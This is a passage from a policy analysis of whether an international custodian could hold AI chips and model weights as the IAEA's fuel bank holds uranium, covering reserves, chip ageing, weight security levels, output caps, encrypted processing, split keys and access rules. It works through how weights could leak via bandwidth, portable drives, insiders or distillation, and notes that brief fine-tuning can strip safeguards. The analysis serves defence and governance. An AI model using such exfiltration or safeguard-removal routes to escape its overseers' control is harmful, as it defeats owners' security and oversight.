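| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | Data centres, models and divided, encrypted weights | Shareholders, with a US majority | Members, and outsiders in good standing | Only with approval above 10²⁷ operations | Plain-English draft treaty |
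| International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (2026) | Most frontier computing power and the models trained on it | The organisation has control; legal title is less clear | Members, for approved uses and within quotas | No, above a falling compute threshold | Outline, longer version in draft |

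## Can AI chips be kept in reserve like uranium?

A warehouse of chips would be the closest copy of the LEU Bank, but none of the main proposals includes one. Uranium is unusually well suited to storage. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so the material that reached Kazakhstan in 2019 will have practically the same enrichment in 2059. The steel cylinders need inspecting and the building needs guards, but the uranium doesn't go out of date, because power reactors commonly run for forty years or more and new light-water reactors, like old ones, use fuel enriched to a few per cent.

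To be of use, a chip must be installed and supplied with electricity, technicians to keep it running and software that still supports it. One chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that measures the AI industry's hardware. A whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips because the servers, network and cooling also need electricity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. In August 2025, Nvidia's CUDA 13.0, the software layer through which programs use its chips, dropped support for the generation that includes the V100, which was then eight years old.

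A government that took delivery of crated chips in a crisis would therefore need a data centre to run them in. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known major AI chip installations in operation. Even the fastest companies need months to build one. SpaceXAI took about eight months to go from clearing the land to a first working cluster at Colossus 2, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and it brought in its own gas turbines to avoid waiting for power. Uranium hexafluoride also needs further processing, but a state that draws on the LEU Bank already has a reactor to use the fuel in.

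### How long a chip lasts

Wear is a smaller problem than people often assume. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026), a newsletter article for investors, collects operators' records on GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells. At Delta, an American research cluster, technicians replaced six GPUs in all, which gives yearly rates of 0.36 per cent for the A100 and 0.82 per cent for the newer H100. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements in 146 days and assumes that Delta has 608 H100s. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of the same cluster, lists 320, which would roughly double the rate, though more than 98 in 100 H100s would still last the year.

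A much worse figure, about 9 per cent a year, comes from Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interrupted jobs, and that most memory errors clear after a restart. GPUs at Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, run heavy workloads for five or six years and then lighter ones for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Google's cloud service kept its P100s until September 2026, nine years after their launch.

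Chips stop being used to train frontier models much sooner. Epoch AI measured the time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The median was 3.9 years, and individual designs ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years. For the wider class of notable models, the median was closer to two years.

Resale prices fall furthest. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found that by March 2026 a used V100 cost $60, 99.4 per cent less than at its release in 2018. An A100 from 2020 cost $1,900, a fall of 84.2 per cent. At Zeoli's rate of 40 cents an hour for electricity and rented space, running that A100 around the clock for a year would cost about $3,500, more than the chip itself. Running it can still be worthwhile, since an A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) also notes that owners can move older chips to less demanding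 work.

Investors are arguing about how fast data centre owners should write this equipment down. A company spreads the cost of a machine over the years it expects to use it, so assuming a longer life lowers the yearly expense and raises reported profit. The largest cloud and AI companies used to assume servers would last three or four years and now mostly assume five or six. Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, estimates that the longer lifespans will understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. In early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta extended the assumed life of most of its equipment to five and a half.

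Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, doesn't find the longer lives unreasonable. Under accounting rules, the life of equipment depends on how long a particular company expects to use it, so two owners of the same chip can honestly give different estimates. An owner who overestimates must also record the loss later, as Amazon did when it took charges of about $920 million, mostly for equipment it had decided to retire early. Zeoli also accepts a six-year life but objects to spreading the cost evenly, because a chip earns most of its money while it is new.

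Much of this dispute is about when profits appear, which would matter little to a custodian. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026), an accounting scholar's attempt to reconstruct one company's stock of chips, makes a more useful distinction between what a chip earns for its owner, what a buyer would pay for it, and what it would cost to buy the same computing capability today. The last, replacement value, can fall sharply while the chip still runs perfectly. Epoch AI calculates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year. At that rate, three years after the custodian paid $100 million for chips, a newcomer could buy equal performance for about $30 million.

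A chip kept in storage also loses the income it could have earned. Zeoli gives the example of an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and rented out for 70 per cent of the hours in a year. It earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second. A custodian that had stored the same card would have given up about $50,000 and still owned a two-year-old chip. Those were exceptionally good years for owners, but any chip that earns most when new would lose its best earning years in storage. Storing uranium costs the owner little beyond interest on the money tied up in it.

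### A reserve of 1 per cent

Suppose a custodian buys 1 per cent of the world's AI compute and then stops buying. In proportion, that is similar to the LEU Bank, whose uranium could refuel three of the world's 440 or so power reactors once. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The reserve's share depends on the total stock of chips, not on sales. But when sales grow at a steady rate the stock eventually grows at the same rate, because recent purchases swamp everything older, and Epoch AI's November estimate has total capacity up 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the reserve's share after *t* years is

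1% ÷ 2.5ᵗ

which gives 0.4 per cent after one year, 0.16 per cent after two and about 0.06 per cent after three. No chip has to fail for this to happen.

If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, a 1 per cent reserve would still be 0.3 per cent of the total after three years. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. The reserve's share falls faster when measured by capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Newer chips are especially good at this work, and the world's capacity for it grew 4.6-fold in a year. That growth would have cut a 1 per cent reserve to about 0.2 per cent.

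The cost of a constant share depends on the size of the stock, which Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, put at 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated in August that the Memphis site had cost $35.8 billion for 1.112 million H100-equivalents, or about $32,000 each including the facility. At that price, the custodian's first purchase of one per cent of the stock, or 202,000 H100-equivalents, would cost around $6.5 billion.

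Over the next year the world would add 30.3 million H100-equivalents, and the custodian would have to buy 303,000 of them. That would cost $9.8 billion if prices stayed the same, or about $6.5 billion if everything in a data centre became cheaper as fast as chips do. Buildings and power connections don't get cheaper that fast, so the real figure probably lies between the two. Even if all costs did fall as fast as chip prices, the bill would then rise by about two-thirds each year, because the amount to buy grows 2.5-fold while a dollar buys 1.49 times as much.

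Industry spending leads to a similar answer. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy put worldwide investment in data centres at almost $1 trillion for 2026, and 1 per cent of that is close to $10 billion. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for chips alone add up to about $196 billion for 2025, so 1 per cent of that year's chips would have cost about $2 billion, excluding servers and a building to house them.

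At the Memphis price, the LEU Bank's one-off $150 million would buy data centres with about 4,700 H100-equivalents. That is around 0.02 per cent of the world's stock, or 1/240 of what Colossus 2 had in August.

| | LEU Bank | Colossus 2 | A 1 per cent reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | 90 tonnes of LEU | 1.112 million H100-equivalents (August 2026) | 202,000 H100-equivalents (March 2026 stock) |
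| Initial cost | $150 million, with running costs to 2036 | $35.8 billion | About $6.5 billion |
| Power for the contents | None | 946 megawatts | About 170 megawatts |
| Cost of keeping its place | Almost nothing | The next expansion takes the total to a projected $58 billion | $6.5 to $9.8 billion in the first year, then rising |

These sites are also getting bigger. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 that the city of San Diego draws on average. The largest planned site, a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A custodian would have to find the electricity before a state asked for help.

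### Better algorithms make old chips more useful

The chips remain useful even as the reserve's share falls, because each chip can do more as methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms improve about sixfold a year, meaning that reaching a given capability takes about a sixth of the computation it took a year earlier. If a cluster needs 100 days to train a model today, it could train an equally capable one in about 17 days next year.

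| Years since the purchase | Reserve's share of world compute | Time to train a model that first took 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 days |
| 1 | 0.4% | 17 days |
| 2 | 0.16% | 3 days |
| 3 | 0.06% | 11 hours |

The last row is a rough estimate. The average rate of improvement may not continue for three years, and some new methods rely on features that older chips lack, such as low-precision arithmetic. Developers also keep many of their methods secret, so a custodian with its own cluster might get only part of the gain. Still, the direction of the estimate is well supported. Epoch AI expects gains in both training and inference to let smaller, cheaper models quickly match today's frontier models.

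More efficient methods also benefit chips outside the reserve. With 2.5 times the hardware and methods six times as efficient, the world could do about 15 times as much work in a year, while the reserve could do 6 times as much. Whether the reserve is still adequate depends on what the custodian promised. If it promised to keep a country's hospitals and tax offices supplied with AI as good as they had before the cut-off, it could do so with an ageing cluster and have more spare capacity each year, unless demand grew faster than efficiency. If it promised access to the frontier, it would have to buy new chips every year.

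### A claim on running machines

These are reasons to base a supply guarantee on the right to use machines that are already running, rather than on a stockpile. The custodian could pay a data-centre company to keep capacity free. It could also buy interruptible capacity, which other customers use at a discount on condition that they give way when the custodian needs it. Either way, the company supplies the building, power and staff, and a state that has been cut off could start work within hours or days.

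Reserving a full 1 per cent, or 202,000 H100s, would still cost about $4.2 billion a year at the March 2026 price Zeoli gives for a one-year contract, $2.35 per chip per hour. Interruptible capacity costs less because the custodian only compensates customers for the inconvenience. If customers would accept the risk of interruption for a 10 per cent discount (a guess, since no such market exists), the custodian would pay about $420 million a year.

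A smaller reserve might be enough. Ten thousand H100s on the same terms would cost about $21 million a year, so the LEU Bank's $150 million would pay for seven years. Even at a tenth of the speed that the draft superintelligence agreement assumes for training, the chips could produce about 90 million 1,000-token answers a day from the hypothetical model with 500 billion weights. That wouldn't replace a frontier company's service to a large country, but it could keep many public services running.

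Training jobs would be the best to interrupt because they save their progress regularly and can resume from the last saved point, whereas a live service stops working as soon as it loses its chips. Meta's Llama 3 training run, the source of the misleading failure rate, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, nearly eight times a day, and Meta still finished the model.

The contract's wording would determine who bears the cost of ageing. If it covered 10,000 particular chips, the custodian would be left with the same shrinking share as in the worked example. The contract could instead specify a fraction of the company's current capacity, or a level of service, such as a number of answers per day from a model of a given standard. The company would then have to keep the hardware behind that promise up to date, and would charge for doing so. It can do this more cheaply than a custodian because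 it is replacing its machines anyway.

A contractual claim on AI chips is weakest when everybody wants chips at once. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose 38 per cent in five months as on-demand capacity sold out. During a shortage like that, a company might earn more by breaking the contract than it would pay in penalties, so the penalty would need to rise with the market price. The US government could also block delivery by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which together own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count.

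A custodian could avoid some of this by owning a data centre and renting it out until a member needed it. At recent prices, the rent would far exceed the running costs. But the custodian would be competing with commercial cloud companies, whereas the LEU Bank's designers took care not to disturb the nuclear fuel market. It would also have to raise billions of dollars before it could help any member.

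### Locking chips away

If the purpose of custody is to keep chips out of use, they can be stored in a warehouse. They need no power, and the custodian loses nothing if they become obsolete. But old chips would have to be stored as well as new ones. *DumpsterCluster* describes how to run a language model with 70 billion weights on $60 V100 chips, so a low resale price is not evidence that a chip is harmless.

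The world's stock of AI chips is growing fast. If the custodian collected every AI chip on Earth and factories carried on as before, 60 per cent of the world's compute would be outside its control after one year and 94 per cent after three. To keep control, it would have to absorb new chips as fast as factories made them or restrict production. Either would be easier than in most industries, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading chips.

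Some chips would still be smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The central estimate, 660,000, is more than three times the size of the 1 per cent reserve.

Chips left outside custody also become more useful as algorithms improve. The 16 H100s that the draft superintelligence agreement would leave undeclared need about two years to reach its upper training limit. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, then three years later the same chips could train an equally capable model in about three and a half days. Any fixed limit on hardware therefore loosens with time, which is why the planned International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would lower its threshold. Storing chips would not slow the spread of new methods, so a custodian would have to keep tightening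 its limits or find some other way to slow that spread.

An ageing cluster is least of a problem under exclusive development, provided the ban on everyone else holds. A consortium such as MAGIC would have no rivals to keep up with, and better algorithms would let it do more each year with the same chips. If the ban failed, it would have to buy chips as fast as its competitors. Cottier found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

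## Can model weights be held in custody when they can be copied?

Inspectors keep track of nuclear material much as a shop keeps track of its stock. They draw a boundary around an area such as a storage building, take the amount present at the last count, add everything that came in, subtract everything that went out, and count again. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the sum as

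MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the stock at the end. MUF stands for material unaccounted for.

The LEU Bank received 60 cylinders in 2019. If it shipped 20 to a customer and took in 15 replacements, inspectors should find 55, and a count of 54 would mean either a bookkeeping error or a missing cylinder. Under the IAEA's safeguards glossary, any discrepancy in material that stays in sealed, countable items is a problem to investigate. Plants that process powder, liquid or gas have to measure their material instead of counting it, so the measurements seldom match the records exactly. The agency expects an error of about 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant and 1 per cent at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. One per cent of 800 kilograms of plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly what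 the agency assumes a bomb needs, so inspectors also use seals and cameras.

The method works because mass is conserved, so stealing uranium leaves less of it behind. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged. If a custodian starts the year with one copy of a model, receives none, releases none and ends the year with one, the sum comes to zero. It would still come to zero if somebody had copied the file every night, so it is no evidence of how many other copies exist.

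Recovery also differs, because police can weigh a stolen cylinder they have seized to confirm that nothing is missing, but nobody can confirm that a thief has deleted every copy of a file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the most widely used study of the problem, from the American research organisation RAND, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

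Misuse of a model is easier to end when its weights stay with its owner. In April 2026, contractors obtained a digital key that let them use Anthropic's Mythos Preview model for about two weeks. They never had the weights, and Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning of their access, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report of the same name.

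### Limits on outgoing data

A custodian can't count copies, but it can limit how much data leaves the building. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Transferring that file would take about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, but about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

The slow connection is still useful because answers are much smaller than the model. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 1 megabit per second can carry 31 answers of 1,000 tokens every second, or 2.7 million a day. A thief would need six months to copy the whole model over the same connection, which gives the custodian time to notice, and the model may have been replaced by then.

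*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of rules for protecting frontier models, makes this kind of cap the last line of defence. Hardware would enforce the cap, so it would hold even if every alarm failed. The weights would stay in a "weight enclave", an isolated network inside a single building, and larger amounts of data would have to be moved on encrypted drives. Operators could use less of the cap by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or by combining results before sending them out.

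The cap depends on the model being much larger than its output, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, and that condition would be hard to meet in a large public service. The small reserve of 10,000 H100s discussed earlier could produce perhaps 45 million answers a day from a model of this size. A connection fast enough to carry those answers, about 17 megabits per second, could transmit the whole weights file in 11 days. A coarser copy, at half a byte per weight, would take less than three days. Dividing the service among many sites would slow the leak at each one, but every site would need its own copy of the weights.

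Some experts whom RAND interviewed thought such caps extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. Each side has a case, because a research site with a few hundred users could easily work within 1 megabit per second, but a national service could not.

Keeping weights in one building also conflicts with distributed training, on which the bridge-power partnership partly relies. Data centres that train a model together must constantly exchange large updates to its weights. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rules might make this infeasible. Their one suggestion, which they call speculative, is to synchronise the sites once a day by carrying drives between them.

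A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from copying the weights onto a portable drive. RAND's stricter standards therefore ban devices near the hardware and, at the highest level, require supervision of anyone who approaches it.

### How well companies protect weights now

RAND grades security by the kind of attacker it should stop. Each of its five levels includes the measures of those below it.

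| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Copies on only a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Approval by several people; software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hackers | Output caps in hardware; encrypted processing |
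| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

In September 2024, Belfield wrote that no company had reached SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, with a few steps towards SL4. Anthropic, for example, lets only approved software run on staff devices and limits outgoing data, but it enforces the data limit in the network, while SL4 requires enforcing it in hardware.

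Even "roughly SL3" may be generous. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company designed its protections against criminals, activists and corporate spies. The company excludes sophisticated insiders and states armed with previously unknown software flaws, which it says no frontier developer can yet stop. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Many engineers at an international custodian would fit that description, and some of their home governments would want the weights.

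Companies are working on stronger protection. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security to learn how much the security would slow its work. It also said it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not built matching physical security, and in May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It aims to strengthen its defences broadly by July 2027. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

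The draft SL5 standard assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unattainable and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government involvement.

An American company could turn to American agencies for help with vetting and defence. An international custodian would have to choose among its members' agencies, some of which might be the attackers it had most reason to fear. If it relied on one government, as Belfield's partnership would rely on the United States, the other members would have to trust that government not to copy the weights.

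### Encrypted processing

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. On an ordinary machine, the operator could read them at that point. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights inside a protected part of the chip.

The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip. The chip uses this key to prove to whoever controls the weights that it is genuine and running only approved software. The controller then sends the chip a separate key to decrypt the weights, which are readable only inside the protected area. The chip encrypts anything confidential before passing it to the rest of the machine.

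The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged the technology not ready for production. Gaps remained in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the server's main processor for part of their protection, according to Thiergart and colleagues, and commercial designs came with no guarantee against physical attack. An attacker might also combine several individually approved operations to extract data. Closing these gaps could take years because chipmakers have to plan security features long before a chip goes on sale.

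Physical attack is a serious risk for an international custodian, because a government that hosts the chips can open them. If Belfield's partnership sent encrypted weights to a licensee in each country, it would have to trust each host government not to tamper with the chips. A custodian that kept all its chips in its own buildings would be less exposed, though it would still have to trust the country where the buildings were located.

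In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring or restricting AI through hardware and found that those most useful for treaties were the least mature. For chip-level controls, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years of development, followed by another 4 years before enough of the new chips are in use. Ansari also argues that hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, as it does with IAEA safeguards. That standard is sensible for limits on training, since inspectors who find a broken seal may still be able to stop the run. It would work poorly for custody of weights, because a thief could have copied the file before anyone saw the broken seal.

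### Keys that several governments share

The custodian can also divide control of a model by encrypting the weights and splitting the key among governments, as in Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", where six of the nine founders would have to agree.

A smaller case shows how this works. Suppose five governments decide that any three of them may unlock a model. The key is a number, and here it will be 7, though a real key would be far longer. The custodian hides it with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It picks two more numbers at random, say 2 and 3, and uses all three to define a curve:

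y = 7 + 2x + 3x²

Each government receives one point on the curve:

| Government | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| y | 12 | 23 | 40 | 63 | 92 |

The custodian then destroys the key and the formula. Any three points determine a curve of this kind, and the key is its height where x = 0. Governments A, B and C can recover it by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Any other three governments would use different multipliers and get the same answer. Two governments can't recover the key, because every possible key fits some curve of this kind through their two points. Real systems use arithmetic based on remainders, which prevents two shares from even narrowing the possibilities.

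With this arrangement, a thief has to steal three shares, and the group can lose two without losing the model. Three governments can block release by refusing to take part. Raising the threshold to four would make theft harder but would let any two governments block release, so a state hoping for help in a crisis would prefer a low threshold. RAND's SL5 forbids any backup method for recovering a key, so losing three shares would make the encrypted file permanently useless.

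Splitting the key also protects against the custodian's own director. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends the industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic already uses a simpler form of shared control by requiring a second employee to approve any request for access to weights. The holders of a split key, however, could be rival governments rather than employees of the same company.

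Split keys control only when somebody opens the file. Once three governments have unlocked the weights on an ordinary machine, its operator could save a decrypted copy and keep using it without the key, even if a government later withdrew its consent. Encrypted processing would help, because the governments could send their key shares directly into the protected part of the chip. If the chip erased the key whenever it lost power, every restart would need fresh consent. But the protection would then be only as good as the chip's security, including its resistance to tampering by anyone with physical access.

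### Models made inside and models handed over

A custodian has the best chance of controlling weights that it created itself. A single isolated facility such as MAGIC could limit outgoing data from the first day. It would still hold many copies, because each checkpoint saved during training contains a full set of weights. But every copy would originate inside the facility, and the custodian could record who had access to each one.

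By the time a company hands over an existing model, its staff have tested it and made altered versions, and the company has served it to customers from several data centres. In February 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists other versions that companies may keep for internal use, including some without safeguards and some that researchers have trained to misbehave for safety studies. It urges companies to make full inventories of these models, which suggests that a custodian could not count on receiving a complete list.

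The same weights can also be offered under different product names. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to invited users but sells Fable 5 more widely, and the two have identical weights. They differ in the separate filters that block dangerous requests. If a custodian took charge of "Mythos 5" while Fable 5 remained on sale, the same weights would still be in use.

The company could certify that it had deleted every other copy, and inspectors could check the data centres they knew about, but they could not prove that no employee, cloud provider or earlier thief had kept one. RAND points out that excellent security around one copy is no help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. A custodian that takes over a model after release has the same problem, because earlier security lapses may already have let copies out.

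### Imitation, rediscovery and open-weight models

Someone who never obtains a model's weights can still copy part of what it does through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training another model to imitate them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers at least about 10,000 transcripts and makes the imitating model clearly better at high-risk tasks in areas such as coding, cyberattacks or biology.

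Limits on outgoing data offer little protection against someone imitating the model from its transcripts. At 10,000 tokens each, 10,000 transcripts would take up 400 megabytes and cross the 1-megabit connection in 53 minutes, compared with 185 days for the weights. The imitator would still need chips and a capable model of its own, and would gain only some of the original's skills. But it would not have to break into anything, because a custodian that served the public would send out such transcripts every day.

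Anthropic tries to make its models' answers less useful for training imitations. It summarises their step-by-step reasoning, and a smaller model rewrites the notes that Fable 5 produces between actions. Other models that the company trained on the altered transcripts gained clearly less skill in coding and cyberattack, though the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic has named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese developers it accuses of copying its models. Better defences against imitation also make stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

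Custody of a model's weights doesn't cover the knowledge that went into making them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories. Someone can pass on a valuable technique in a short conversation or pick it up from a glance at a screen. Protecting this knowledge from the most capable states could require isolated offices and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. These measures would be difficult for an international body whose researchers come from many countries and eventually go home.

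Other developers may also discover the same methods without a leak, and as algorithms improve, matching a model held in custody takes less computation each year. Custody of the original weights would not prevent this, which is one reason to control hardware as well.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best private ones, so withholding a frontier model delays access to similar capabilities by months unless governments also restrict later releases. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that no single country could contain open-weight models, because people can copy and share them across borders. The website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models of all kinds by 2025, and ordinary computers can run compressed versions of some of them. Gomes also cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that training a model on a few dozen examples can remove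 its safeguards within minutes.

Gomes argues more broadly that restriction without an attractive alternative sends users to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and unmonitored providers. Monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more users where auditors can see their activity. A custodian could provide such a service. Gomes accepts that it would not attract people who want to avoid supervision, and these are the people withholding is chiefly meant to stop.

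### What copying does to each purpose

A custodian can no longer withhold a model once a single copy leaks to someone with enough chips to run it. Custody can make such a leak less likely, particularly if the custodian trained the model itself and never offered it to the public. The IAEA has an easier task because someone who steals uranium gets a fixed amount and must steal more to build the next bomb. Someone who steals a model can run it indefinitely and give copies to others.

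Exclusive development is somewhat less fragile. A thief would gain the consortium's current model but, if the ban on large chip clusters held, would struggle to train a successor or serve many users. The consortium could then move ahead again. But it would still lose its monopoly over whatever the stolen model could do, which might already include serious cyberattacks.

Copying is an advantage for a supply guarantee, because a supplier could deposit a copy with the custodian without disrupting its commercial service. Software companies have a similar practice called source-code escrow, in which a supplier leaves a program's code with a neutral agent, who releases it to customers if the supplier goes out of business. The custodian would keep the encrypted weights in several secure places and, if the supplier withdrew, run the model for eligible states.

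A deposit of this kind might have helped the European organisations that lost Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks in June 2026. The custodian would have needed the weights beforehand, because the American order that stopped the service could also have stopped the transfer. Enough shares of the key to unlock the model would have had to be outside American control. For example, if the United States had held one share of five and any three could unlock the model, it could not have blocked release alone. The custodian would also have needed chips ready to run the model, along with the supplier's software.

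The deposit should also include the supplier's safeguards. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights, so a custodian that received only Fable 5's weights would in effect have Mythos 5, the more dangerous product. The custodian would also need the filters and staff who could maintain them after the supplier left.

The custodian would have to check that the supplier had deposited the right file. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether answers in its live service come from a particular set of weights. If outsiders could run such a test, the custodian could compare the deposited model with the one customers were using. It would repeat the check whenever the supplier released a new version. Replacing a deposit means sending another 2-terabyte file, whereas a reserve of 1 per cent of the world's chips would cost billions of dollars every year.

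States can already use open-weight models for free, and no supplier can take them back. A deposited copy of another model is worth having if it is noticeably better than these, or if changing models would be disruptive. For example, a hospital that had tested its software with one model could resume work with a deposited copy of that model, but would have to test everything again if it switched to another. The deposit would need to be the model the hospital was using, even if newer ones were available.

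Each deposit also creates another copy that could be stolen. Depositing an older model would be safer, because its theft would add little to what anyone could already download. But a state could download those alternatives too, so the safest deposits would be the least useful to it, except for providing continuity.

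## Who would decide what users may run?

A state cannot use a deposited model or reserved computing time until someone permits it to run something. For the LEU Bank, the IAEA's Director General makes the equivalent decision once, when checking the buyer against the published criteria. The IAEA does not have to ask what the electricity is for, because the fuel is no more dangerous when the power station supplies an army barracks as well as a hospital.

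The same chips can serve a hospital, a weapons laboratory or a company training a new frontier model, and they can switch from one to another in minutes. A custodian would therefore have to keep deciding what users may run, because if it only approved the buyer, it would not know what the chips were being used for.

### Is AI too general to ration?

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, think this difference ruins the comparison. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and weapons dominate its politics. AI is useful in almost every sector, and most of its uses have nothing to do with weapons. Horowitz and Kahn would leave decisions about those uses to bodies that already know the sector, such as the US Food and Drug Administration for medicine or the International Civil Aviation Organization for aircraft.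 They also argue that an export cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get, and that AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them and competitors will eventually make their own.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) support controlling AI through hardware. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, they compare training to enrichment, but concede that enriched uranium has a narrower set of likely uses than a highly capable model. They would therefore limit controls to industrial quantities of AI compute, and to risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs. Belfield adds that in 2024 only a few companies could carry out a frontier training run, and each did so once or twice a year. A regulator could examine every such run without knowing what anyone else was computing.

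No user could carry out a very large run unnoticed. The small reserve in the earlier example has 10,000 H100s. At the chip speed that the draft superintelligence agreement assumes, a run of 10²⁷ operations, the point at which "Intelsat for AGI" would require approval, would occupy all of them for about three years. A run of 10²⁶ would take 16 weeks. But a run at the agreement's own ceiling of 10²⁴ would take the whole reserve only 27 hours, so a user with a tenth of the chips could pass that ceiling in less than two weeks.

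The threshold must also keep falling as algorithms improve. At a sixfold improvement a year, the 10²⁶ operations that Belfield described as the emerging standard in September 2024 would need to fall to about 3 × 10²⁴ two years later. Sastry and colleagues also warn that some narrow models could be dangerous despite needing little compute. A job's size can therefore identify an attempt to build a new frontier model, provided someone keeps lowering the threshold, but it is a poor guide to whether a modest job is harmful. Horowitz and Kahn are right about modest jobs, which would make up nearly all of a custodian's work.

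### How shared computers choose their users now

Europe already shares large computers among many countries. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) owns or co-owns supercomputers that national centres operate. The European Union gets time on them in proportion to its share of the funding, according to ENCCS (2021), a Swedish centre that trains and supports supercomputer users. A Governing Board sets the rules for using that time.

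Companies and researchers apply for time through the "AI Factories", centres built around these machines. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list 44 countries and territories whose residents may apply to use the older machines, among them Israel, Tunisia, Türkiye and Ukraine. Time is free, but users generally agree to credit the facility in their publications, contribute to events that share the results, and submit a final report.

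Companies choose among three sizes of allocation:

| Type of access | Amount of time | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small trials | First come, first served; review takes at most 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours over at most 3 months | Approval within 4 working days |
| Large Scale | More than 50,000 GPU-hours, for up to a year | Two deadlines a month, each followed by an evaluation |

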